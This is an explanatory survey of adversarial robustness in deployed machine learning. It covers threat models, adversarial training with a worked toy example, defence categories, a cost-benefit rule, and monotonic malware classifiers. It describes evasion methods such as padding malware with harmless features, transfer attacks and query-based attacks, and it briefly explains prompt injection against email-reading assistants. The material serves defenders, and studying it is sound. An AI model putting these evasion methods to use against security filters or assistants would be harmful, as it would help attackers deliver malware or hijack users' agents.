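# Adoption of Adversarial Robustness Techniques in Deployed Machine Learning

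## What the techniques are and what counts as adopting one

Adversarial robustness techniques make a machine-learning model harder to fool with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that an attacker has deliberately altered so that the model gets them wrong. The problem is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy and glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes work from 2004 on fooling spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to generate adversarial examples automatically, for neural networks as well as simpler models.

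In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) shifted the colour values in a photograph of a panda by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. An image classifier called GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence (University of Idaho, *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2024). A person cannot tell the two pictures apart. Models that classify files have the same weakness. When Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025) changed just 13 bytes of a file, the model that Gmail used to sort attachments mistook its type 90% of the time, and the file still worked.

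The adversarial examples that real attackers make are often cruder than this. Vassilev and colleagues recount that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A defence that stops one attacker may do nothing against a better-informed one, so a claim of robustness means little without a *threat model*, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Threat models usually limit the changes with a *perturbation budget*, a cap on how much the attacker may alter an input, such as ten bytes of a file or a small shift in the brightness of each pixel.

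For photographs, the budget stands in for a human judgement that the image still shows the same thing. An attacker with no limit could replace the panda with a real gibbon, and the model would then be right. Malware doesn't need this judgement, because a file that still does its damage is still malware, however many bytes the attacker changed. Nasr and colleagues therefore count bytes mainly to gauge how hard an attack is and to compare defences. Studies of language models mostly do without a budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, because any text might set off the failure. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in content that an AI assistant reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. It raises the same difficulty, because nobody can set a sensible limit on how many words a malicious email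 may contain.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between gray-box. A black-box attacker can query the real system repeatedly, adjusting the input each time, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, in a *transfer attack*, the attacker builds a substitute model, finds an adversarial example that fools it, and uses that example on the real model. This often works because different models tend to learn overlapping boundaries between categories. Because of both methods, keeping a model's weights secret gives it only limited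 protection.

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) summarises how many published defences withstood the attacks known at the time and then failed against adaptive ones. A company that has tried only off-the-shelf attacks has not tested its defence against an attacker who knows about it.

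A *realisable attack* changes a real object without stopping it from working. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that cause errors in face recognition and put black and white stickers on road signs to make a classifier mislabel them. An attack that alters a PDF has to preserve the bytes that a PDF reader needs. Many published attacks exist only as changes to a model's numerical input, which makes them weaker evidence that a deployed system is in danger.

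### How adversarial training works

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks generated against it, paired with the correct answers. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical by finding a cheap way to generate the attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave it the form that became standard:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

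Here θ is the set of weights, x is an input, y is its correct label, and D is the source of the data. The alteration is δ, and Δ is the set of alterations that the budget allows. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

The inner "max" searches the permitted alterations for the one that most increases the model's loss on a given input, which is what an attacker tries to do. The outer "min" adjusts the weights to make the loss on those worst cases as small as possible, averaged over the data (the 𝔼). Without the "max" and the alteration, the formula describes ordinary training.

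*Lecture 11* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes adversarial training in practice as a loop of three steps: taking a batch of labelled inputs, finding the worst alteration of each input for the current weights, and updating the weights on the altered inputs.

One pass through the loop can be worked out by hand for a small enough model. A toy malware classifier might measure two features of a file, the amount of scrambled code (x₁) and the amount of ordinary text (x₂), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂, so its weights are (2, −1), and it flags any file that scores above zero. A malicious file with features (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the model flags it. The usual logistic loss for a malicious file is ln(1 + e^(−score)), which here is 0.37.

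For the inner search, suppose the budget lets the attacker move each feature by up to 0.3. A linear model needs no real search, because the worst alteration always moves every feature the full distance against the sign of its weight. The attacker therefore strips out some scrambled code, which lowers x₁ to 0.3, and pads the file with text, which raises x₂ to 0.7. The score falls to 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, the file gets through, and the loss doubles to 0.74.

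The outer update then changes the weights by one step of gradient descent. For this loss and a malicious file, the step adds the learning rate times the probability the model gives to the wrong answer times the features of the altered file. The wrong answer ("harmless") has a probability of 0.525, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the step is 0.5 × 0.525 × (0.3, 0.7), or about (0.08, 0.18). The weights move from (2, −1) to (2.08, −0.82). The original file now scores 0.92, and the altered one scores 0.05, which is just high enough for the model to detect it.

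Ordinary training would have taken its step on the unaltered file instead. The resulting weights, (2.09, −0.94), give the original a score of 0.88 and the altered copy −0.03, so the altered copy still evades detection. The adversarial step shrank the weight on ordinary text, the feature the attacker had inflated, by more than the ordinary step would have.

The toy example also shows why tiny changes to the input can have a large effect. The attacker can shift the score by at most the budget times the sum of the weights' sizes, here 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. In a model with thousands of inputs, each with a modest weight, changes too small to see can add up to a large shift. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this as the main reason adversarial examples exist.

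Deep networks have no exact formula for the worst alteration. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the input back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Training requires a lot of computation because this search runs for every batch, and Vassilev and colleagues add that the resulting model usually does worse on ordinary inputs.

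Because of that tradeoff, there are two accuracy figures to ask for. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and *robust accuracy* is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered within a stated limit. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the model that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 64% accuracy against transfer attacks and 46% against a strong white-box attack. Those figures are old, but Rando and colleagues still describe resistance to small perturbations as a largely unsolved problem.

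Vendors may instead quote an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. To interpret this rate, readers need to know which attack was used and how many attempts were made. If an attack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A *certified defence* proves that a model's output cannot change for any alteration of the input within a stated limit, which none of these measurements does. It does not prove that the output is right, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that even an input the attacker has already altered can receive a certificate.

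### Four things that companies call robustness

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) separates provable defences from empirical ones, and divides the empirical ones into robust training, detection of altered inputs, and purification, which tries to remove the alteration. Someone judging a product needs a slightly different division, based on what the company changed.

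The clearest case of adoption is a deployed model that the company trained on attacks. A robust model in one of the company's research papers is not evidence about its product, and training on messy or noisy data is different from training on attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on noise with training on attacks, using a classifier of handwritten digits. With ordinary training, it misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Two versions trained on random noise of the same size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, which is no real improvement, while adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%. The attack was a simple one-step method, so even the 17.9% figure understates the model's vulnerability to stronger attacks. A vendor's model may be robust to blur, rain or static, as advertised, and still have no protection against an attacker.

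A company can also deploy a model or preprocessing step that it designed to resist attacks, without necessarily training the model on attacks. Examples include purification and randomised smoothing, a certified defence that runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Together with adversarial training, these are *model-level* defences, meaning that the protection is in the model itself or in how it processes input.

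*System-level* defences are the filters, permissions and checks around the model. They include a limit on how many queries one account may send, a rule that an assistant must ask before making a payment, and a separate detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The detector belongs here even though it may well be a neural network, because the model behind it stays as vulnerable as before. The same categories apply to language models. Of the defences Rando and colleagues list, training against known successful attacks is adversarial training, random preprocessing is resistant design, and external classifiers are system-level.

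Some techniques test a system without changing it. Vassilev and colleagues define *red teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026) lists some of the common tools, including Microsoft's Counterfit for security assessments, PyRIT for automated red teaming and garak for scanning language models. A company's announcement that it uses one of these tools shows that someone looked for flaws. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contains both attacks and defences, so a company that says it uses the toolbox could be testing its models or defending them.

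Testing alone does not count as adoption here. If a company tests its model and then retrains it or adds a filter, the retraining or filter counts under its own heading. Many products combine several kinds of protection, and a claim of "robustness" can refer to any of them.

### How good is the evidence?

The best evidence of adoption is a paper that researchers wrote with the product team. For example, Nasr and colleagues, who include Google employees, describe the attack and the defence and report that the defence is running in Gmail. A company's own statement, in a blog post or a technical document, is weaker evidence. Its writers know what the company deployed, but they also choose what to disclose and can easily omit the attack, the budget and the number of attempts.

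Inference from outside tests is weaker still. An outsider can see that an attack failed but not why. The model may have resisted it, a filter may have caught it first, or the attack may have been poor, and these explanations belong in different categories above. Even strong papers contain some evidence of this kind. Nasr and colleagues infer Gmail's other filters from which attachments got through, and they say only that Gmail "likely" has further layers. Outsiders may also be testing the wrong model. Gmail's sorting model, for example, no longer matches the version Google released publicly.

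When there is no evidence, the right conclusion is usually "unknown". Companies rarely disclose their defences. Rando and colleagues complain that developers of closed language models patch them as new attacks appear and often do not report the changes, so a model can gain a defence without outsiders knowing. Attacks may also go unreported. Mink and colleagues suspect that there are more attacks than the known cases, partly because attacks on models are hard to detect.

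### Three groups of systems

How serious a missing defence is depends on what the system is for. Malware and spam filters, phishing detectors, and face recognition systems that check identity all exist to stop adversaries, and they are attacked often. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check people's identity, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020.

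Other systems, such as driver assistance, can also injure people when they make mistakes. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on these systems, including altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. But many other things can make a car misread the road, and its designers have to consider all of them.

The remaining deployments are ordinary consumer products, such as photo search, dictation and music recommendations, where fooling the model usually leads to a minor error like a wrong song or a garbled sentence.

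The groups overlap. Gmail is a consumer product, but its attachment scanner exists to stop adversaries. An AI assistant also seems like a consumer product, but it can face adversaries once its owner lets it read email from strangers and spend money. It is safer to classify each part of a product separately, based on who would want to fool it and what they would gain.

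## Deciding whether a system needs protection

A defence against adversarial examples costs money to run and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, so it is worth having only if it prevents enough damage to justify both. That depends on who gains from fooling the model, what they can see and change, whether they have an easier way to get the same result, how much damage a successful attack does and who bears the loss, and whether anyone would notice the attacks and repair the weakness. Taking these questions in order saves work, because if nobody gains from fooling a model, there is no need to find out how many queries the attack would take.

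### Who gains

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), an early critique of the field, recommends starting from a realistic attack, ideally one that someone has already made on a real system. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes one with an obvious motive. In 2018 two fraudsters got past the face recognition check in China's tax system. They ran high-definition photographs of people through a deepfake app and fed the results to the model through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. This gave them false identities for a shell company that issued fake tax invoices.

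*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) suggests estimating how likely an attack is by weighing the attacker's benefit against the attacker's costs. The designer then combines that likelihood with the damage the attack would do to get the risk, and compares the risk with the price of a countermeasure. The attacker's gain, which affects how often attacks come, can differ greatly from the victim's loss, which determines how much each attack matters.

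### What attackers can see and change

Research papers often give the attacker more access than a real one would have. Eykholt and colleagues examined a published attack on a model that flags suspicious access to hospital records. In this attack, a nurse or doctor who wants to open a forbidden record makes other requests to disguise the forbidden one. An attacker with a full view of the access logs hid the forbidden request 77% of the time and the disguising requests every time. With a partial view, those rates fell to 70% and 25%. Even the partial view covered about 24,700 requests a week, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of only about 140. The IT staff might see all the requests, but they could bypass the model.

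*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) checked such assumptions more widely by asking 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. 34.6% reported the access needed for a black-box attack.

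Limits on queries tended to be either very strict or absent. Outsiders could make no queries to 36.5% of the systems and fewer than 100 to another 15.5%, while 15.6% had no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but eight of the eleven published black-box attacks that the researchers compared needed a number in that range. Roughly a quarter of the systems allowed enough queries for an attack that takes 1,000.

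These figures describe access, which an attack needs but which does not guarantee success. They are also self-reported, so they omit openings that respondents do not know about. In one case that Eykholt and colleagues collected, researchers noticed that the email security company Proofpoint was attaching its model's scores to the headers of the emails it scanned. They sent many emails through Proofpoint's system, trained a substitute model on the scores, and used the substitute to design emails that got past the real model. In another case, a misconfigured server at the face recognition company Clearview AI exposed source code and security credentials.

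A secret model may also be derived from a public one. Almost half of the respondents to a survey by Grosse and colleagues had further trained a third-party model on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and use it to prepare an attack. A buyer can't assume that a security-minded team has fixed these weaknesses, because respondents who knew more about security did not report tighter access.

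### Whether an easier attack exists

An attacker with enough access to compute a model's gradients may still prefer another method. Gradients, which most published attacks use, show how each small change to an input would alter the model's output, and the attacker follows them to the most damaging change. The central claim of "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Apruzzese and colleagues, is that real attackers rarely do this because guesswork and knowledge of the trade take less effort.

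One reason is that the model is often a small part of what an attacker has to beat. Facebook's spam defences have four layers. The first three check for bots and scripts, for fake or stolen accounts, and for behaviour unlike that of normal users. The last is the content classifier, the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer stopped them. One co-author of the paper works at Meta, so the description is first-hand, but the paper gives no figures for how much spam each layer stops.

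The 100 phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe also come from this paper. The researchers selected them by eye from pages that a security company's detector had marked as uncertain and passed to human analysts in July 2022. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Phishers have used tricks like these for decades.

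This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that attackers use nothing else. The researchers looked only at pages that the detector was unsure about. A page that fooled it completely would have received a low phishing score and never reached an analyst, so the sample leaves out the most successful attacks. It is also very hard to tell from a finished page whether its maker used gradients. In their talk slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They also searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found only a handful of relevant reports, but few companies would publish such an incident.

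Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, thought that computing the alteration costs an attacker little compared with the engineering needed to build a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable signature. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when so many more common attacks already got through.

A 2021 contest shows how hard it is to measure the effort an attack takes. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but fooled seven detectors, and four teams succeeded with every page and detector. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, used only 320 queries but submitted their last entry on day 42. The contestant in third place worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Researchers who count only queries would conclude that the winning attack took the least effort. But 42 days overstates the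 winners' work, because they were partly waiting to see what their rivals did.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to models that detect network intrusions. Outsiders normally can't query these models, and the measurements they use are so tightly linked that an attacker can't change one without affecting others. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this setting. However, it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its account of what real attackers do, so it isn't independent confirmation.

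### When the sophisticated attack is the cheap one

In the same contest, however, the fourth-place team made 9,982 queries, apparently with a script that needed little human effort. If a system allows unlimited queries, an automated search can take less effort than an attack that relies on knowledge of phishing pages. And if the maker of the tool that Berlin described publishes or sells it, other attackers don't need to build their own.

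Openly released models make attacks even easier. Nasr and colleagues could use gradients to attack Gmail because Google had publicly released the same model, and they describe this as easier than disguising malware by hand. The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients depends on other methods taking less effort, and the phishing evidence for it dates from 2022.

Models can still need protection, since the blurred and cropped logos did confuse a commercial detector. The evidence affects which attacks to defend against, because training a phishing detector on invisible changes to pixels may not help it handle a cropped logo.

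### What a success costs and who pays

An attack can fool a model without hurting anyone. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people screenshots that included phishing pages which had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some of these pages deceived most participants, even IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others. A page that fools the detector but not the reader wastes a few seconds. If a theft costs its victim $1,000 and one reader in five falls for the page, the average loss per missed attack is $200. The study can't be used to estimate that rate, since people judging screenshots have nothing at stake, but it does show that a company should first fix the failures that also fool people.

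The company that decides whether to buy a defence is often not the one an attack would harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar et al., 2020) reports that many of the organisations interviewed pushed responsibility up to their suppliers. One respondent bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to make it robust. But the provider may not be liable for a customer's losses, in which case it has little reason to add protection that the customer assumes is already there.

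### Whether anyone would notice

Attackers who need many queries may be detected before they succeed. Eykholt and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR10 photographs with a black-box attack that keeps querying until the model makes a mistake. Without monitoring, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials. It took an average of 63 queries against an ordinary model and 72 against an adversarially trained one, a difference within the margin of error.

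They then added a detector called Blacklight, which stores the last 50 queries and flags any new query that closely resembles one of them. It caught 76 of 100 attacks on the ordinary model and 87 of 100 on the adversarially trained one. Monitoring was more effective than adversarial training against this persistent attacker.

Attackers can get around such a monitor by putting enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones, though this makes the attack slower and more expensive. They can also spread their queries over many accounts, which the experiment did not test because it had only one user. A transfer attack may send nothing to the real system until the adversarial example is finished.

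Detecting an attack is only useful if someone then repairs the weakness. The phishing-detection company that supplied pages to Draganovic and colleagues sends uncertain ones to human reviewers and uses the results to improve its models, so a new trick should work against it only for a limited time. It is hard to know how many companies could do the same. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered so evenly around the midpoint of the scale that the researchers couldn't use them.

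### A break-even rule

The answers to these questions can go into a single comparison. For an average input, a defence pays for itself when

$$a\,g\,L > (1-a)\,c\,E + R$$

The left side is the loss the defence prevents. The attack share *a* is the fraction of inputs that are attacks of the kind the defence is meant to stop, the gain *g* is the extra fraction of those attacks that it stops, and *L* is the loss from each missed attack. The right side is the cost of the defence, where *c* is the drop in clean accuracy, *E* is the cost of an error on an ordinary input, and *R* is the running cost per input.

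An experiment by Eykholt and colleagues gives an idea of realistic values for *g* and *c*. Adversarial training raised accuracy under a strong white-box attack from 2.25% to 51.59%, a gain of about 0.49, and cut clean accuracy from 93.07% to 82.60%, a drop of about 0.10.

The two examples below use invented numbers. Suppose that a malware filter scans a million files, 1% of which are attacks (a = 0.01), and that each missed attack costs $200. A defence that raises the share of attacks stopped by 50 percentage points (g = 0.5) stops 5,000 more attacks and prevents $1,000,000 in losses. If clean accuracy drops by 0.2 percentage points (c = 0.002), the filter makes 1,980 more errors on ordinary files, which cost $1,980 at $1 each. The company should adopt the defence if it costs less than about $998,000 to run.

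Suppose that a photo tagger labels a million pictures, one of which is an attack (a = 0.000001). The defence again stops an extra half of attacks, and a missed attack costs $1, so the expected saving is 50 cents. Clean accuracy drops by two percentage points (c = 0.02), which means 20,000 more wrong labels. At one cent each, they cost $200, so the company should not add the defence.

The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged and running costs at zero, to reverse the answer.

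| Input | Malware filter | Reverses if | Photo tagger | Reverses if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack share, *a* | 1 in 100 | below about 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | above about 1 in 2,500 |
| Gain in attacks stopped, *g* | 0.5 | below about 0.001 | 0.5 | never |
| Loss per missed attack, *L* | $200 | below about $0.40 | $1 | above about $400 |
| Drop in clean accuracy, *c* | 0.002 | never | 0.02 | below about 0.00005 |
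| Cost per ordinary error, *E* | $1 | above about $505 | $0.01 | below about $0.000025 |

The attack share is the input to worry about for the malware filter. Even if 1% of files are malicious, most of those may be plain malware that nobody has altered to fool the model. If fewer than one file in 50,000 is an attack of the relevant kind, the defence costs more than it saves. The cost of errors matters too, because blocking an important contract costs far more than $1. If the defence lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points and each error cost $50, the added errors would cancel out almost all the benefit.

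For the photo tagger, either the attack share or the loss per attack would have to rise 400-fold, or both would have to rise 20-fold. A defence that barely reduced accuracy would pass only if it also cost less than 50 cents per million photos to run.

Companies rarely know their attack share because they can't count the attacks they miss. They can still calculate the break-even share and judge whether the true share could plausibly exceed it.

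### Security products and consumer products

People often claim that security products adopt these defences and consumer products don't, and there is some reason to expect this. Attackers constantly try to evade malware filters because they have to get past them to deliver malware, and a missed attack can be expensive. Hardly anyone attacks a photo tagger, so defending it would give all its ordinary users slightly worse labels to prevent a rare and minor problem.

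But mistakes on ordinary inputs are also a serious problem for security products. Draganovic and colleagues report that companies tune their phishing detectors to minimise false alarms, even though this lets many phishing sites through (more than 9,000 in one month at one company). Such a company will probably be reluctant to adopt a defence that adds false alarms. The head of AI at Sophos, also a security company, argued against prioritising adversarial examples.

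For some security products, a defence costs more than it saves because attacks are rare among the inputs they process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one network connection in ten million is an attack designed to fool an intrusion detector. Even if each missed attack costs $10,000, a defence that raises the detection rate for these attacks by 50 percentage points saves only $0.0005 per connection. If it also wrongly flags two more ordinary connections in every thousand, and each takes $1 of an analyst's time, it costs four times what it saves.

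A defence can also be worth its cost in a consumer product. If the photo tagger also screened uploads for banned images, one photo in 1,000 might be an attempt to fool it, and each miss might cost $5. The same defence on the same model would then save more than 12 times what it costs. Facebook, Gmail and AI assistants that read email are also consumer products with adversaries, and the share of their inputs that are attacks is a better guide to whether they need protection than their status as consumer products.

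Whether a company adopts a defence can depend on how much of the loss it is liable for. Suppose two email services face identical attacks and could both run the malware defence above for one cent per file. A service that has to cover the full $200 loss saves $1 per file and pays about 1.2 cents. If the other service covers only 1% of the loss and its customers bear the rest, it saves one cent per file, which is less than it pays. The second service would decline the defence even though it is clearly worthwhile for its customers, and a law that made it compensate them could change its decision.

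### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats *a* and *g* as fixed, but attackers react to defences. Some will design adaptive attacks, which lower *g*. The malware defence has a wide margin, so it would still be worthwhile if *g* fell from 0.5 to 0.05, but a defence that barely passes the rule at first may soon fail it. Other attackers will look for an easier target, perhaps in another part of the same system. Nasr and colleagues therefore aim to make the model robust enough that it is no longer the weakest part of the system. Beyond that point, more robustness adds little protection until the company strengthens the other parts.

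Averages can also mislead. One loss of $20 million costs as much as 100,000 losses of $200, but a company might survive only the small ones. Harm can grow faster than the error rate. A mail filter that wrongly blocked one message in ten would lose its users, which is much worse than 100 times the harm of wrongly blocking one in a thousand. The "ordinary" inputs to a malware filter include unaltered malware, and if a defence makes the model miss more of it, the average error will cost far more than $1.

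Finally, the rule compares a defence only with doing nothing, although the same money could pay for query monitoring, human review or better detection of fake accounts. Apruzzese and colleagues see value even in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A cheap defence of this kind that doesn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs can be a better purchase than a stronger one that does, so a company should run the calculation for each option and compare the margins.

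## Choosing a defence for malware and spam filters

Malware and spam filters got defences against adversarial examples earlier than most deployed systems because attackers constantly test these filters. But false alarms also do harm by blocking legitimate files and messages, which rules out many defences that look good in research papers.

### Constant testing and costly false alarms

According to a 2019 Microsoft blog post, malware authors usually test each new version against antivirus products on their own machines and adjust it until nothing detects it. They release it only then, so antivirus companies start every campaign at a disadvantage. Underground evasion services make the testing easier. Microsoft's first countermeasure was at the system level. It runs many of its models in the cloud, where it can watch anyone who tests malware against them.

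Adding harmless content is one of the oldest ways to evade malware and spam filters. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces it back more than twenty years, to a demonstration that a few "good words" typical of legitimate email could get spam past a filter. Later researchers padded malicious PDFs and cut their scores on the PDFrate detector from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Another group got phishing pages past Chrome's classifier in much the same way.

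False alarms matter because harmless files far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a filter scans a million files, of which 1% are malicious, and it catches 62% of the malware and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It will stop 6,200 malicious files and block 9,900 harmless ones. Antivirus companies, like the phishing-detection companies described earlier, therefore let some attacks through to avoid false alarms. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how the company's antivirus at first let new ransomware run because Microsoft had set the blocking threshold high to protect legitimate programs. If a defence makes harmless files look more suspicious, the company has to raise the threshold further and then misses more malware.

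### A score that padding can't lower

In the toy malware classifier from the first section, adversarial training shrank the negative weight on ordinary text, which makes padding less effective but doesn't stop it. A *monotonic classifier* does stop it. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, define the property as

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

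Here x and x′ are the features of two files, and x ≤ x′ means that no feature is lower in the second file than in the first. The classifier's output f must then be at least as high for the second file. An attacker who can only add features therefore can't turn a detected file into an undetected one, even with full knowledge of the model and no limit on the number of changes.

In a logistic model, forbidding negative weights is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores a program on whether it rewrites many files (r), whether it uses a *packer*, a tool that hides a program's code (p), and how many pages of ordinary text it contains (t). Ordinary training might produce the score −1 + 2r + 2p − t. Training with the constraint might produce −2 + 1.5r + 2p, with no weight on text. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns each score into a probability that the program is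 malware, and the filter blocks any program above 50%.

| Program | r | p | t | Ordinary model | Monotonic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1 | 1 | 0 | 95% | 82% |
| The same ransomware with five pages of text added | 1 | 1 | 5 | 12% | 82% |
| The same ransomware without the packer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 38% |
| Legitimate backup program | 1 | 0 | 3 | 12% | 38% |

Adding five pages of text gets the ransomware past the ordinary model, but even five thousand would not get it past the monotonic one. The last two rows show the monotonic model's drawback. It can't use the text that lets the ordinary model distinguish the backup program from the unpacked ransomware, so it gives both programs 38%. Any threshold low enough to catch the ransomware would also block the backup program.

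Other kinds of model need the monotonicity constraint throughout. Incer and colleagues used decision trees, with software that enforces the constraint at every split. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last layer of a neural network, a white-box attack still succeeded every time, because added features could lower the values in earlier layers. A vendor who says a model is monotonic should be able to show that this holds from the features through to the score.

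### Which features an attacker can only add

The guarantee depends on the judgement that attackers can't lower the features being right. Incer and colleagues therefore assessed how easily an attacker could change each feature used by an earlier malware detector. They kept features that are hard to change, or easy to change in only one direction, and dropped those that an attacker can switch both on and off. They kept eight of the thirteen feature categories, one of them only in part.

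An attacker can easily make a program import a software library it never uses, but can't remove one it needs without finding another way to do the same job. File operations are also easier to add than to remove, since ransomware has to read and write most of the files on a disk. The researchers excluded internet addresses because an attacker can move to another server. They reworked some other features. For example, they merged all packers into a single feature, because swapping one packer for another would otherwise switch one feature off and another on.

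Digital signatures show how hard these judgements are. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers can't get a trusted company to sign their malware, so they counted the absence of a trusted signature as suspicious. Microsoft designed its monotonic models to ignore signatures because attackers were obtaining them. Some attackers impersonated registered businesses to get certificates, and the people behind the LockerGoga ransomware signed it with a trusted certificate. Incer and colleagues trusted only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones. That would exclude most impostors, but not an attacker who stole a certificate from one of those signers.

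Incer and colleagues tested both classifiers on programs that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had collected between 2011 and 2014. The ordinary classifier detected 74.6% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, and the monotonic one detected 61.9% with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. They call the difference in detection, about 13 percentage points, the cost of security. However, the ordinary classifier also had all the features that they had dropped from the monotonic one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the constraint and how much from losing those features.

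Herzog and colleagues have since reduced the loss in detection performance caused by the monotonicity constraint. They tested detectors on 224,965 Android apps, training them on apps from 2021, updating them every month and evaluating them up to the end of 2024. Their main measure was F1, which is high only if a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms. Monotonic decision trees like those of Incer and colleagues scored 23.9 out of 100, 37% lower than the 38.1 for ordinary trees. The new design, MalSets, scored 38.4, 20% lower than the 48.1 for the same design without the constraint. MalSets also beat ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison.

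The attackers in this study added up to 100 pieces of harmless apps to each malicious one but never got past a monotonic detector. A white-box attack got past one of the existing non-monotonic detectors 64% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

MalSets loses less because it eases the problem of the backup program. The other detectors looked for 10,000 features chosen in advance. For 32% of the malware, none of these features distinguished it from some harmless app, so a monotonic detector could not flag the malware without also flagging the app. MalSets converts the text of every feature, including those that never appeared in training, into a list of numbers, and the share falls to 3%. At each position in the list, it keeps the highest value among all the app's features, so adding a feature can raise that value but never lower it. It then combines these maximums using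 weights that can't be negative.

### Running a monotonic model beside an ordinary one

A company can avoid most of the loss in detection by running a monotonic classifier alongside its ordinary one. Incer and colleagues tested this by flagging a file whenever either model did. In one combination, the monotonic model detected 56% of malware and the ordinary one 69%. Together they detected 73% with about 1% false alarms, which nearly matches the ordinary classifier used alone. An attacker can still hide the 17% that only the ordinary model catches, but can't hide the other 56% by adding features. Both models have to run at stricter thresholds than they would alone, because their false alarms mostly fall on different files.

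Microsoft deployed its first monotonic logistic models in the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018, within a year of the paper by Incer and colleagues. By the time of the 2019 post, three monotonic classifiers ran alongside the ordinary ones, each aimed at different attacks. The monotonic classifiers detected less malware overall but caught some that the ordinary models missed because of harmless features. One of them was the only model to block malware on about 200,000 devices in an average month.

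This is good evidence that the models were useful, though Microsoft gave neither a false-alarm rate nor a total to compare with the 200,000. Some of the malware may also have contained harmless features for reasons other than fooling a model.

Microsoft combines its classifiers in a *stacked ensemble*, in which a further model makes the decision from all their outputs. Unlike flagging a file whenever either model does, this may lose the guarantee. Padding lowers the ordinary model's score, and the lower score may lead the final model to let the file through. Microsoft has not explained how the final model weighs its inputs, so the guarantee covers three components but not necessarily the whole antivirus.

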